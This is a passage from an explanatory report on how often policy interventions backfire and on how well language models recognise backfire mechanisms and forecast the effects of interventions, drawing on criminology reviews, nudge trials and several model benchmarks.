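| Follow-up visits after reports of family violence | 10 | 2 |
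| Military-style boot camps for offenders | 32 | 5 |
| Drug courts, which supervise treatment | 154 | 5 |
| School programmes against bullying | 53 | 1 |
| Early parent training | 55 | 0 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for offenders | 57 | 0 |

Some of the 22 harmful results may be due to chance. The usual statistical test wrongly finds harm in about one in 40 programmes that have no effect. If 400 of the effects came from such programmes, about 10 would look harmful by chance. The count can also miss real harm, because a trial may be too small to distinguish it from chance. Only two of the seven Scared Straight trials count as harmful here, although the trials together show that the visits increased offending.

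Welsh and Rocque warn that a programme with one harmful result is not necessarily harmful overall, since 10 of the 22 evaluations also found good or neutral effects on other outcomes. Their figure also omits some famous failures, such as the Cambridge-Somerville study, which none of the 15 reviews included. The reviews also left out programmes aimed at places, such as extra patrols or street lighting. *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of such programmes and found that the large majority reduced crime, usually by a modest or moderate amount.

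Trials of nudges cover a wider range of policies. A nudge, such as a reminder, changes how people receive information or choices while leaving them free to choose and without significantly changing what they pay. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) gathered 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two large American organizations that test nudges for governments. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. This average doesn't show how many nudges backfired, but Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, concludes from the wider literature that a few do.

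Nudge trials also give a small test of Hirschman's belief that governments correct their mistakes. Collins, in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, quotes research showing that cities adopted 30 per cent of the nudges that had a statistically significant benefit in trials and 25 per cent of those that appeared to do harm. Many of the apparent harms may have been due to chance, so the cities did not necessarily adopt nudges that backfired. But the trial results seem to have hardly influenced their decisions, which is closer to what Sowell would expect. Regulators can learn, as when they tightened the rules on HFC-23 credits, but a forecaster should not assume that they will.

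### No effect, partial offset and reversal

Partial offset could be common even if reversal is rare, because counts of harmful results leave it out. A programme that prevents 50 crimes when its planners expected 100 will still count as a success in a trial that compares it with no programme. A finding of "no significant difference" is also ambiguous, because the programme may have had no effect, or a benefit or harm too small for the trial to detect.

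A trial can measure a benefit accurately and still miss an offsetting change in something it doesn't measure. Suppose a letter leads 100 more people to get a flu vaccination at a pharmacy, but 60 of them would otherwise have gone to their doctor for it. A trial that counts only pharmacy vaccinations would show a gain of 100, although only 40 more people were vaccinated. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) found, across 123 trials, that nudges tended to have smaller effects when researchers measured outcomes broadly enough to include such substitution.

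Whether an intervention seems to have backfired can depend on which outcome is measured. Many American employers enrol staff in a pension plan automatically and let them leave or change their contributions. Sunstein discusses Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes's argument that automatic enrolment often reduces total savings, because people stay at a low default rate. Suppose a firm has 100 employees on equal pay. Without automatic enrolment, 50 join and save 8 per cent of their pay, so total savings are 4 per cent of the workforce's pay. With it, 90 take part, but 70 of them stay at the default of 3 per cent and only 20 choose 8. Participation nearly doubles, but total savings fall to 3.7 per cent of pay. If 10 of the 70 chose 8 per cent instead, total savings would rise to 4.2 per cent, so knowing that people tend to stick with a default is not enough to predict a reversal.

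### Why impressions mislead

Journals make interventions look better than they are when they prefer to publish successes. DellaVigna and Linos's *RCTs to scale* found that nudges in the academic journals it examined had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points, about six times as large as in the government trials. The paper attributes about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse.

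The results of small trials vary widely by chance. If a reminder really raises attendance by 1 point, some small trials will show a rise of 7 points and others a fall of 5. A journal that prints only the large rises will exaggerate the benefit and hide any sign of harm. Harmful results also seem to have been hard to find in criminology, since 15 of the 22 that Welsh and Rocque identified came from dissertations and unpublished government reports.

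Popular writing has the opposite bias, because a reversal makes a better story than a policy that worked roughly as planned. People repeat such stories even when the evidence is poor, as they did with Delhi's cobras and the "backfire effect" of fact-checking. Hirschman noted that people also overlook welcome side effects, because these create no problem to solve.

These biases need not cancel out. Someone who reads mostly journals may expect too much of a new programme, while someone who reads mostly popular economics may expect it to backfire. Language models learn from both kinds of text, and how often a story appears in them is a poor guide to how often such events happen.

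### Why good advisers give false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of interventions backfire. This is close to Welsh and Rocque's rate for crime prevention, but the rate in other fields could be very different. Suppose also that an adviser gives warnings for 90 per cent of the interventions that will backfire and for 30 per cent of those that won't.

Of 1,000 interventions, 50 will backfire, and the adviser warns about 45 of them. She also warns about 285 of the other 950. Only 45 of her 330 warnings are right, or about 14 per cent. In general,

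share of warnings that are right = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of interventions that backfire, h is the share of those that she catches, and f is the share of the rest that she wrongly flags. The table keeps h at 90 per cent.

| Interventions that backfire (b) | Others wrongly flagged (f) | Warnings per 1,000 | Correct warnings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 306 | 9 | 3% |
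| 5% | 30% | 330 | 45 | 14% |
| 5% | 10% | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 20% | 30% | 420 | 180 | 43% |

Catching every backfire would barely make the adviser's warnings more reliable. If she flagged all 50 but still gave 285 false alarms, only 15 per cent of her warnings would be right. To make them much more reliable, she has to give fewer false alarms.

Overall accuracy is a misleading way to judge her. She is right about 710 of the 1,000 interventions, while someone who never warned about anything would be right about 950. Her advice is still useful, because the interventions she warns about have a 14 per cent chance of backfiring, compared with 5 per cent for all 1,000 and less than 1 per cent for those she doesn't warn about.

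A government that cancelled everything she flagged could still do a lot of damage. In Welsh and Rocque's data, about 37 per cent of the non-harmful effects were beneficial. If that share holds among her 285 false alarms, the government would lose about 106 useful programmes to prevent 45 harmful ones. It would do better to treat a warning as a reason to check, as J-PAL did with its two-week survey in Rwanda.

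Many false alarms come from knowing how an intervention can backfire but not under what conditions. Young offenders can learn bad habits from one another, and Welsh and Rocque found four harmful youth programmes whose format they could classify as group or individual, all of which worked with groups. An adviser who flagged every group programme would have caught all four, but she would also have flagged many programmes that reduce youth crime. One study of after-school activities found that young people were more likely to encourage one another's misbehaviour when the activity was loosely organized. The adviser should therefore ask how much unstructured time the programme allows, and whether it mixes serious offenders with teenagers who have barely been in trouble.

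She should also start from the record of similar programmes instead of applying the same backfire rate to every programme. Five of the 32 boot camp evaluations, about 16 per cent, found harm. If boot camps really backfired at that rate, about 36 per cent of her warnings about them would be right, even if she got no better at telling good programmes from bad.

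## Whether language models recognize a known mechanism in a new case

To avoid false alarms, an adviser has to recognize a mechanism by its causes rather than by the kind of story it usually appears in. Retelling the tale of Delhi's cobras doesn't show that a language model can do this, because so many books and articles repeat the tale that a model can learn to reproduce it from its training text. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested could similarly define concepts they often failed to use.

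A model would give better evidence of recognizing a mechanism if it could identify the same causal structure in a different topic and reject a similar case that lacks it. The cobra effect's structure is a reward for removing something that is easy to produce, and four invented cases separate this structure from the effect's topic.

| New case | Topic like the cobra story? | Cobra effect likely? |
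|---|---|---|
| A town pays 10 coins for each dead rat, and anyone can raise a rat for 2 coins | Yes | Yes |
| A library pays volunteers for each torn page they mend, and nobody watches them | No | Yes |
| A town pays 10 coins for each dead viper, and raising a viper costs 50 coins | Yes | No |
| A library pays volunteers by the hour to mend torn pages | No | No |

A model that went by topic alone would predict a cobra effect in both towns and in neither library. It would be right about the rats and the hourly pay, and wrong about the vipers and the payment per page. It would therefore get full marks on a test with only the first two cases and zero on a test with only the last two.

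The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether models can match short stories or turn descriptions into diagrams of feedback loops. These tasks are related to recognizing the mechanisms behind perverse outcomes but do not test it directly. None of the studies has a model predict whether an intervention will backfire.

### How often people see the likeness

People often miss such similarities too. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue around it, and weak rays would destroy neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

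Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive along different roads at the same time. Pedone et al. (2001) summarize how often people found the solution with several rays in experiments of this kind:

| What people had | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | About 10% |
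| The fortress story, with no hint to use it | About 30% |
| The fortress story and a hint to use it | About 80% |

Most people who could apply the story therefore did not notice by themselves that it was relevant.

The two cases need to have similar problems as well as similar solutions. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, some students read a version of the story in which the general splits his army to stage a parade that the whole country can see. Even with a hint, only 49 per cent solved the tumour problem, compared with 76 per cent of those who read about the attack and 8 per cent of those who read no story.

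A story can also mislead. In a smaller experiment with ten students per group, one group read that the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten then proposed cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, although the problem ruled out an operation, compared with 43 per cent of students in the other groups. Students who had read the attack story also suggested fewer alternatives to the solution with several rays (1.2 on average, compared with 2.1 for those who read no story). An adviser thinking of the cobra story might likewise overlook other ways a bounty could fail.

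Most tests of language models resemble the experiments with a hint, because researchers present the stories together and ask which ones match. A council that asks a chatbot to comment on its bounty gives no such hint. A council that knew to ask about perverse incentives would already have partly noticed the problem. A high score for matching stories is therefore weak evidence that a model would warn of the danger unprompted.

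### Matching stories by structure

*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,096 questions based on short stories that illustrate proverbs. Each question contains a story and two candidate stories, only one of which illustrates the same proverb. That matching story is called a near analogy if it also shares the original story's topic, and a far analogy if it doesn't. In one question, the original story is about someone whose hard work at the office earns a reward. The right answer is about a couple who get through hard times, and the wrong one is about another office worker, whose efforts end in rejection.

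The researchers tested two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. When asked to compare the events of the stories step by step, both models did well on near analogies but did worse than guessing on far ones.

They then tried to improve the matching by abstracting each story first. The model split a story into events and gave each event a general label, so that "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload". A separate program paired the events of one story with those of another and chose the candidate that matched best overall.

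| Correct answers (guessing gives 50%) | Qwen, near | Qwen, far | Llama, near | Llama, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model compares the events step by step | 79% | 42% | 75% | 41% |
| Program matches the events as worded | 67% | 24% | 66% | 20% |
| Program matches the general labels | 67% | 46% | 64% | 46% |

The labels roughly doubled the program's score on far analogies, but the program still did no better than a coin toss. They helped more on a second set of 360 questions, which has shorter stories and four candidates, so guessing would score 25 per cent. On this set, the best labels raised the program's score from 17 to 46 per cent with Qwen and from 16 to 45 per cent with Llama. When the models compared the events directly, Qwen scored at most 41 per cent and Llama at most 28 per cent.

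The hardest questions set a far analogy against a look-alike that shared the original topic. Matching events by their labels never got more than 42 per cent of these right. Results improved when the model reduced each story to a single general phrase. With this method, Qwen did better than guessing on every type of question, and Llama did too when it also compared the phrases step by step.

But labels can be too abstract. For near analogies, labels that kept some detail worked best. Gick and Holyoak described a student who concluded only that the general had new information, so perhaps the doctor might get some too, which is true but too vague to suggest a treatment. For policy cases, "people responded in a way the planners had not expected" is also too vague, because it fits the cobra effect and the rebound effect equally well. "People bred snakes" is too specific, because it doesn't cover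 the rats in Hanoi.

The scores also depended heavily on the instructions. Without reasoning step by step, Qwen got 88 per cent of the near analogies right when asked for each story's overall message, but 52 per cent when asked to pair up the events. A score from one set of instructions can therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model.

Khojasteh and colleagues also criticized both sets of questions. In the shorter stories, grammar can reveal the answer. One story begins with a judge who "made a sentence for the crime", and its match with a doctor who "made a diagnosis of the disease". The proverb stories have a flaw that matters more for policy. Two of them can count as analogous even though they end in opposite ways, because one illustrates the lesson by following it and the other by ignoring it. A bounty that removes snakes and a bounty that fills a town with them could both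 illustrate a proverb about rewards, but a forecaster has to predict which outcome will occur.

### What larger models change

Larger models do much better on the proverb stories. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked models to score 20 candidate stories by how closely each paralleled a given story. The candidates included near analogies, far analogies and look-alikes.

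Their main measure, mean average precision, is 1 when a model ranks every true match above every other story. If there are two true matches and the model ranks them first and fourth, for example, the score for that list is

(1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82, while two small Llama models scored about 0.35. An easier measure to interpret is how often a model scored a true match higher than another story. The two larger models did so about 89 per cent of the time and the Llama models 45 to 49 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

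Weakness on far analogies has therefore been found in small models, and the best models may not share it. McGovern and colleagues did not report results for near and far analogies separately, so the larger models may still have made most of their mistakes on the far ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from late 2025, and their developers have released stronger models since.

In the tumour experiments, most people missed the parallel until someone pointed it out. That is hard to reconcile with McGovern and colleagues' further claim that humans "effortlessly" perceive such parallels. A model that overlooks a far analogy may be making a mistake that people often make too.

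### Knowledge that the answers do not show

A model may also contain information it fails to use in its answer. To look for it, researchers record the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether two stories are analogous.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, did this with Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, and the 360 questions with shorter stories. For each question, they kept only the right answer and a look-alike that shared many nouns with the original story. The probe, using numbers from the middle of the model's computation, told the true matches from the look-alikes about 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

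A probe could get this result just by detecting repeated nouns, without any information about structure, because the look-alikes share many nouns with the original story and the true matches share few.

In a second, more informative measurement, Lee and colleagues checked which words in two stories had the most similar internal representations. In one matching pair, "water" corresponded to "air" and "house" to "lungs". When the model answered correctly, the original story usually lined up better with the true match than with the look-alike. When it answered wrongly, the original lined up better with the look-alike at most stages of the computation, but slightly better with the true match in the middle. In these cases the model may have partly detected the right structure before the shared topic outweighed it.

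They also studied simpler analogies, such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They used only analogies for which the model had learned both facts, so missing knowledge could not explain a wrong answer. For three older models, including Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers corrected 32 to 38 per cent of the errors by replacing the first pair with one from an analogy that the model had solved. In the remaining cases, they copied the model's internal numbers for the second item (here, Jane Austen) to the word "as", which corrected another 26 to 38 per cent. These later gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried many places to copy from and to and reported the best. Still, the gains suggest that the models had often identified the relation but failed to apply it to the new pair. By contrast, people who were given a hint usually managed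 to apply the fortress story.

McGovern and colleagues found a much larger gap on a different task, identifying lines with parallel phrasing in the Latin sermons of Augustine. A probe of a small Llama model scored 0.93, while the model's own answers scored only 0.18. But parallel lines usually stand next to each other in a sermon, and a program that used only the distance between lines scored 0.98. The probe may therefore have detected position more than phrasing. On the proverb stories, the probe and the model's answers both scored about 0.35, so there was no sign of hidden knowledge.

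The evidence that models recognize more analogies than their answers suggest is modest and comes from small or old models. A council sees only the answers, so it can't use what a model recognizes but doesn't express. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to improve a model, because failing to recognize an analogy and failing to apply a recognized one need different remedies.

### Turning descriptions into feedback loops

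A model can draw the causal structure of a single case as a loop diagram, with a plus or a minus on each link, instead of comparing two cases.

*How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on descriptions made from nonsense nouns, in sentences of the form "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are". This kept the models from relying on what they already knew about a topic. The 24 tests ranged from a single link to five overlapping loops.

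OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5 passed all 24 tests. GPT-4o found every link but passed only 10, and its 14 failures all involved the same error. When a sentence said that less of one thing meant less of another, it marked the link with a minus sign, even though the two quantities move in the same direction.

One wrong sign on a causal link can reverse a forecast. Suppose a council writes that it allows fewer watering days when people use more water, and that people use less water when it allows fewer days. The first link is a minus and the second a plus, so the loop is balancing and the rule limits water use. If a model marks the second link as a minus too, the loop becomes reinforcing. The diagram then shows each new restriction increasing water use, a backfire that the council's description doesn't support.

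Later models have largely overcome this problem. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026) reported results for seven Google and Anthropic models on *BEAMS*, a set of benchmarks for software that helps people build simulations. All seven passed at least 83 per cent of the tests with nonsense words, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all of them.

The models did much worse when they had to work out the causes in a real situation, such as a pandemic or a change in an organization. The benchmark gave them a short background text and checked whether each model's causal diagram included every variable and link that experts considered essential. Four of the seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, passed one of the three tests, and the other three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed none.

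These failures are weaker evidence against the models than they look. A diagram fails if it omits one essential link or gets one sign wrong, even if the rest is right. Three tests are also far too few for a reliable score. When the same seven models had to build complete simulations, which is harder, they passed one or two of three tests. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran the same diagram tests on a wider range of models, which passed between none and two of the three on real situations. Leitch warned that these results were only indicative, and they cover models available by early 2026, which developers have since improved on.

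Leitch's results on another task point to a possible source of false alarms. The models had to add new links to an existing diagram without changing the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 passed all eight tests. Models that ran on a desktop computer passed between zero and six, although some failures were timeouts. These models tended to drop old links and to invent new ones that completed a loop the text only implied. A model that diagrammed the sprinkler rule this way might add residents' fear of missing their turn, and the resulting backfire, for a town where nobody was afraid.

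Models generally did best when someone else had already worked out the structure. In one group of BEAMS tests, they received a finished simulation and an analysis of which loops dominated at which times, and had to explain the simulation's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 passed five of these six tests. Metcalf and Schoenberg therefore advise users to describe the important variables and suspected loops themselves. A council that could do this would already have done much of the work of foreseeing a backfire.

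Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also better at explaining errors than correcting them. In discussion, both passed all seven tests that asked them to find and explain errors in a simulation. When they had to deal with the same errors through a tool for building simulations, Opus passed three of the seven tests and Gemini passed none.

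## How well language models forecast the effects of real interventions

Even a correct loop diagram of the sprinkler rule would not show the council how much water the rule will save. Researchers can test that kind of forecast by asking a model to predict a study's result and comparing its answer with the actual result. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models could predict the size of effects, and two others, which share a set of findings from economics and finance journals, tested whether models could predict the direction. None of the four measured how often models predicted a backfire, but they did measure abilities needed to predict one.

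### Simulated survey respondents

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others do not, and everyone answers the same questions.

The researchers described an imaginary American to GPT-4 and asked how that person would answer a question, either with or without reading the message. They repeated this for many imaginary people and calculated the predicted effect from the difference in average answers, rather than asking GPT-4 for the effect directly. For example, if those who had read the message gave a policy an average of 60 points out of 100 and the others gave it 54, the predicted effect was 6 points.

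GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects, where 1 is perfect, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier draft covering 476 effects. The correlation stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory cannot explain it. But the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones.

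Forecasts can contain such errors and still correlate highly with the real effects, because the correlation stays the same when every forecast is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. Suppose three messages change the share of people who get vaccinated by −1, 1 and 3 percentage points.

| Message | Real effect | Forecast that doubles every effect | Forecast that adds 2 points to every effect |
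|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Both forecasts have a correlation of 1 with the real effects, but the first would lead a health department to spend too much on message C, and the second would hide that message A backfires. Some researchers have proposed using models only to rank interventions, because the models exaggerate effect sizes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such rankings are coarser than they look. Even an exact ranking would show only that message A is the worst of the three, not that it does harm.

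The correlation between GPT-4's forecasts and the measured effects was weaker in 15 megastudies, which covered 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions against the same outcome, and these interventions often differ little, which may make them harder to rank. Experts' pooled forecasts did about as well as GPT-4's in these studies. According to Bickley, combining human and model forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

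Survey experiments are also a poor guide to many of the mechanisms that cause backfire, because respondents gain nothing by gaming a question. For example, a model that perfectly simulated the Americans surveyed about the Haifa day-care fine would have predicted that the fine would work. Fine-tuning models on trial data has had mixed results. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues improved predictions for unseen studies, but *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) found that models specialized for trials in Ghana and Sweden did not reproduce how the interventions changed behaviour.

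### Forecasts from researchers' plans

Newer models have been tested on a wider range of interventions, from school phone bans to online buddies for job seekers. Economists often register a plan for what they will do and measure before a study begins. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models such plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of which report randomized experiments.

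Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, which show how much an outcome varies between people. This puts test scores and incomes on the same scale. The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people choose, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so that error is about 2.7 percentage points.

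Whether 2.7 points is a small error depends on the size of the effects. The government nudges that DellaVigna and Linos studied raised take-up by only 1.4 points on average, so a forecaster who always predicted zero would have made only small errors on many of them. Vivalt therefore compared the models with simple benchmarks, using mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging, so that an error of 0.2 counts four times as much as one of 0.1.

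| Forecaster (same 21 papers) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicts zero | 0.040 |
| Predicts the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was 47 per cent lower than the error from always predicting zero and 39 per cent lower than the error from predicting the average. Part of the remaining error came from chance variation in the trials' results, which accounted for nearly two-fifths of Astra's squared error on the questions where Vivalt could estimate it.

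A harder benchmark is to predict each trial from earlier trials of the same intervention and outcome. Vivalt tried this with an older collection of development studies and got a median error of 0.093 standard deviations. The effects in that collection were larger, so Vivalt scaled them down to match. Astra's error was still lower (0.021 compared with 0.035), but the difference could be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether a model predicts better than a good set of past trials, though many interventions have no such set.

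Each model also gave a range meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the models, the range contained the result between 75 and 83 per cent of the time, and for GPT-5.1 it did so 65 per cent of the time. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so a user could tell to some extent which forecasts to trust. The forecasts exaggerated effects only mildly. When Astra's forecast was 0.10 standard deviations higher, the result was about 0.086 higher on average. If Astra had doubled every effect, as GPT-4 roughly did, the result would have been only 0.05 higher.

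A model could get such scores by remembering the results, so Vivalt took several precautions. Each model forecast results only for papers released after its training data ended, and had no web access. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had already appeared in places such as conference abstracts, slides or news reports. The models also had to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the sample but some for excluded papers, which suggests that this check can detect leaks. Finally, Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had forecast best, and every model still beat the average of the remaining papers.

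The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of questions, because three papers whose plans included pilot results supplied 611 of Astra's 862. Leaving them out, however, raised Astra's error only from 0.021 to 0.023. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer, so the forecast would probably be worse for a council that described its sprinkler rule in two sentences.

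The results are weak evidence of how well models predict backfire, because relatively few of the effects were negative. Suppose 95 of 100 interventions improve an outcome by 0.10 standard deviations and the other 5 worsen it by the same amount. A forecaster who always predicts an improvement of 0.10 misses all 5 backfires, but her average error is only 0.01, because she is exactly right in 95 cases and wrong by 0.20 in 5. A forecaster who gets every direction right but overstates the size of every effect by 0.05 has an average error of 0.05, five times as large.

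### When a related study points the other way

Before advising Rwanda, J-PAL had to judge whether a result from Kenya would hold there. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on problems of this kind. Its benchmark contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Language models extracted the findings and labelled each as a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect or a mixed result. Three economists checked 206 findings and approved 83.5 per cent of them. A final filter then removed the more doubtful findings.

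The best models chose the right label about 84 per cent of the time when given only a treatment, an outcome and a short description of the setting. In a second test, with 415 questions, they were also given the result of a related study. In one example, a model is given the effect of higher subsidies on insurance take-up in the Chinese province of Jiangxi and has to predict their effect on an American insurance exchange.

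The two studies had the same label in 291 of these pairs, so always copying the related study's label would have been right 70 per cent of the time. The models averaged 74.75 per cent, only slightly better. When the two studies had different labels, the models' average fell to 44.27 per cent. To find out why, the researchers repeated the questions without the related study, and again with an unrelated one.

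| What the models saw besides the question | Accuracy when the studies agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| An unrelated study | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| The related study | 87.7% | 44.3% |

The related study explains only part of the low score. The models got just 55.8 per cent of the same questions right without it, so these questions were harder to begin with. Seeing the related study lowered their accuracy by another 11.5 percentage points. Seeing an unrelated study instead lowered it by about a third as much, and the rest of the drop probably came from relying on a precedent that did not apply.

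The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, largely avoided the mistake of copying a precedent, so the mistake is not inherent to language models. Gemini was right in 81 per cent of the cases where the studies disagreed, compared with 66 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 48 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 14 per cent for the small model Qwen3-8B.

Gemini may have been more accurate because it remembered some of the papers. When Lee and colleagues described 68 findings and asked for their sources, Gemini correctly gave the paper's title, an author and the journal for 78 per cent of them, compared with an average of 23 per cent for the 12 commercial models. However, models were not consistently more accurate on findings whose source they could identify. On 101 new pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025, Gemini's accuracy fell from 91 to 82 per cent, while the average for all 19 models fell by less than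 3 percentage points. The new pairs also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, and this comparison included both pairs that agreed and pairs that disagreed.

People find these questions hard too. Three economists each answered ten questions from the second test. On the questions where the studies disagreed, the economists were right 47 per cent of the time and the commercial models 36 per cent, but there were too few questions for the difference to mean much.

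Two studies can disagree without either intervention having backfired. A subsidy may raise take-up in one place and have no detectable effect in another, and a decrease is a good result if the outcome is unemployment. One study found an increase and the other a decrease in only 50 of the 124 disagreements. On those 50, seeing the related study lowered accuracy by 17 points.

### Findings of no effect

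The models did worst when the correct answer was that a treatment had no significant effect. Averaged across the benchmark's tasks, they identified 19 per cent of such findings, compared with 78 per cent of increases and 64 per cent of decreases. Random guessing among the four labels would have identified 25 per cent.

The models' failure to predict null findings is partly a reasonable response to the benchmark. Most of the benchmark's findings are increases or decreases, so a model that cannot tell which findings are null will score best by never predicting a null. Some of the null findings may also come from studies too small to detect a real effect.

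The same habit would be costly in a field such as crime prevention, where null results are common. A model that identified only 19 per cent of the 391 null effects that Welsh and Rocque counted would be wrong about 316 of them. A city that relied on it would pay for many programmes that have no detectable effect.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that models also rarely predicted no effect when proposing hypotheses about research puzzles. Nearly all models did so in fewer than 0.4 per cent of cases. Human scientists also did so rarely, in 0.8 per cent of cases.

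Older models also rarely expressed uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting from their questions and added "unknown" as a possible answer, GPT-4o chose it less than 10 per cent of the time.

Asking a model for the size of an effect may avoid some of these problems. If an intervention does nothing, a forecast of 0.01 standard deviations is almost right, and the model does not have to predict whether a trial will find the effect significant. So models can make small errors in Vivalt's study and still do poorly on null findings in EconCausal. A council would learn more by asking a model how much water the rule will save, and with what confidence, than by asking whether the rule will work.

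### A political lean in the errors

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, looked for political bias, starting from the 10,490 findings in EconCausal. Without revealing the result in each case, the team asked four language models what effect a supporter of government intervention would expect and what effect a supporter of free markets would expect. On a rise in the minimum wage, for example, the market view is that employers will hire fewer people, while the intervention view is that employment will hold up.

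The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched one of the expectations in 878 of these, the intervention view in 507 and the market view in 371. The researchers then tested 20 models on these findings.

| Average accuracy | Evidence favoured the intervention view | Evidence favoured the market view |
|---|---|---|
| 13 commercial models | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% |
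| All 20 models | 70.3% | 59.8% |
| All 20, on findings matched for difficulty | 69.0% | 59.5% |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the evidence favoured intervention. The other three, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did better when it favoured the market, by 3.3, 0.9 and 0.4 points. Across all models, the gap averaged 20 points in health care and 15 in welfare policy, but only 1 point in trade.

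Findings that favour the market view might simply be harder to predict. To check, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of each finding from 1 to 5, and compared 352 findings of each kind, matched by difficulty rating and policy field. The average gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still did better on findings that favour intervention. However, GPT-5-mini was shown each result, and it may have rated some market-side results as difficult because it shared the other models' bias. In that case, matching would hide part of the bias.

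Models may also do better on intervention-side findings because they predict increases better than decreases, whatever a finding's politics. Controlling for this reduced the estimated advantage by about 11 per cent, but the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high for intervention-side findings as for market-side ones.

When the models were wrong, their errors leaned only slightly towards intervention. Among the commercial models, about 2 more errors in every 100 matched the intervention view than the market view. The evidence for a gap in accuracy is therefore better than the evidence for a strong tendency to give pro-government answers. The accuracy gap also tended to be smaller in newer models, so it may be different in models released since.

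This bias could affect warnings about backfire, because many well-known claims that a policy backfires are market-side predictions, such as Charles Murray's argument that welfare increases poverty. A model that gets market-side findings wrong more often may label some of these claims false when they are true. The study did not separate backfires from other results, so it does not measure how often this happens.

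### What a forecast can tell a council

On this evidence, a council with a detailed plan could reasonably ask a current model for the likely direction and rough size of the plan's effect. If the council's engineers promise a saving of 100 units and the model predicts 20, the engineers should check their assumptions. But a predicted saving is weak evidence that the plan will not backfire, because a model that never foresees a backfire can still usually get the direction right.

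The known weaknesses also bias forecasts in different directions. A model that too rarely predicts no effect will overrate useless programmes. One that relies too much on precedent will predict success if it has just been shown a successful programme, and may wrongly predict that a sound bounty will backfire if it has just been shown the case of Hanoi's rat bounty.

The model's range may be more useful to the council than its single best estimate. Suppose the model predicts a saving of 70 units, with an 80 per cent range from −20 to 160. If a tenth of the probability lies below that range, the forecast implies a 10 per cent chance that the town will use at least 20 units more, and a somewhat higher chance of any backfire. That risk would justify looking more closely at how residents are likely to respond. Vivalt's results show that most models' ranges contain about the right share of results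 overall, but not whether harmful results fall below those ranges as often as predicted.

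## How to test a model's knowledge of these mechanisms

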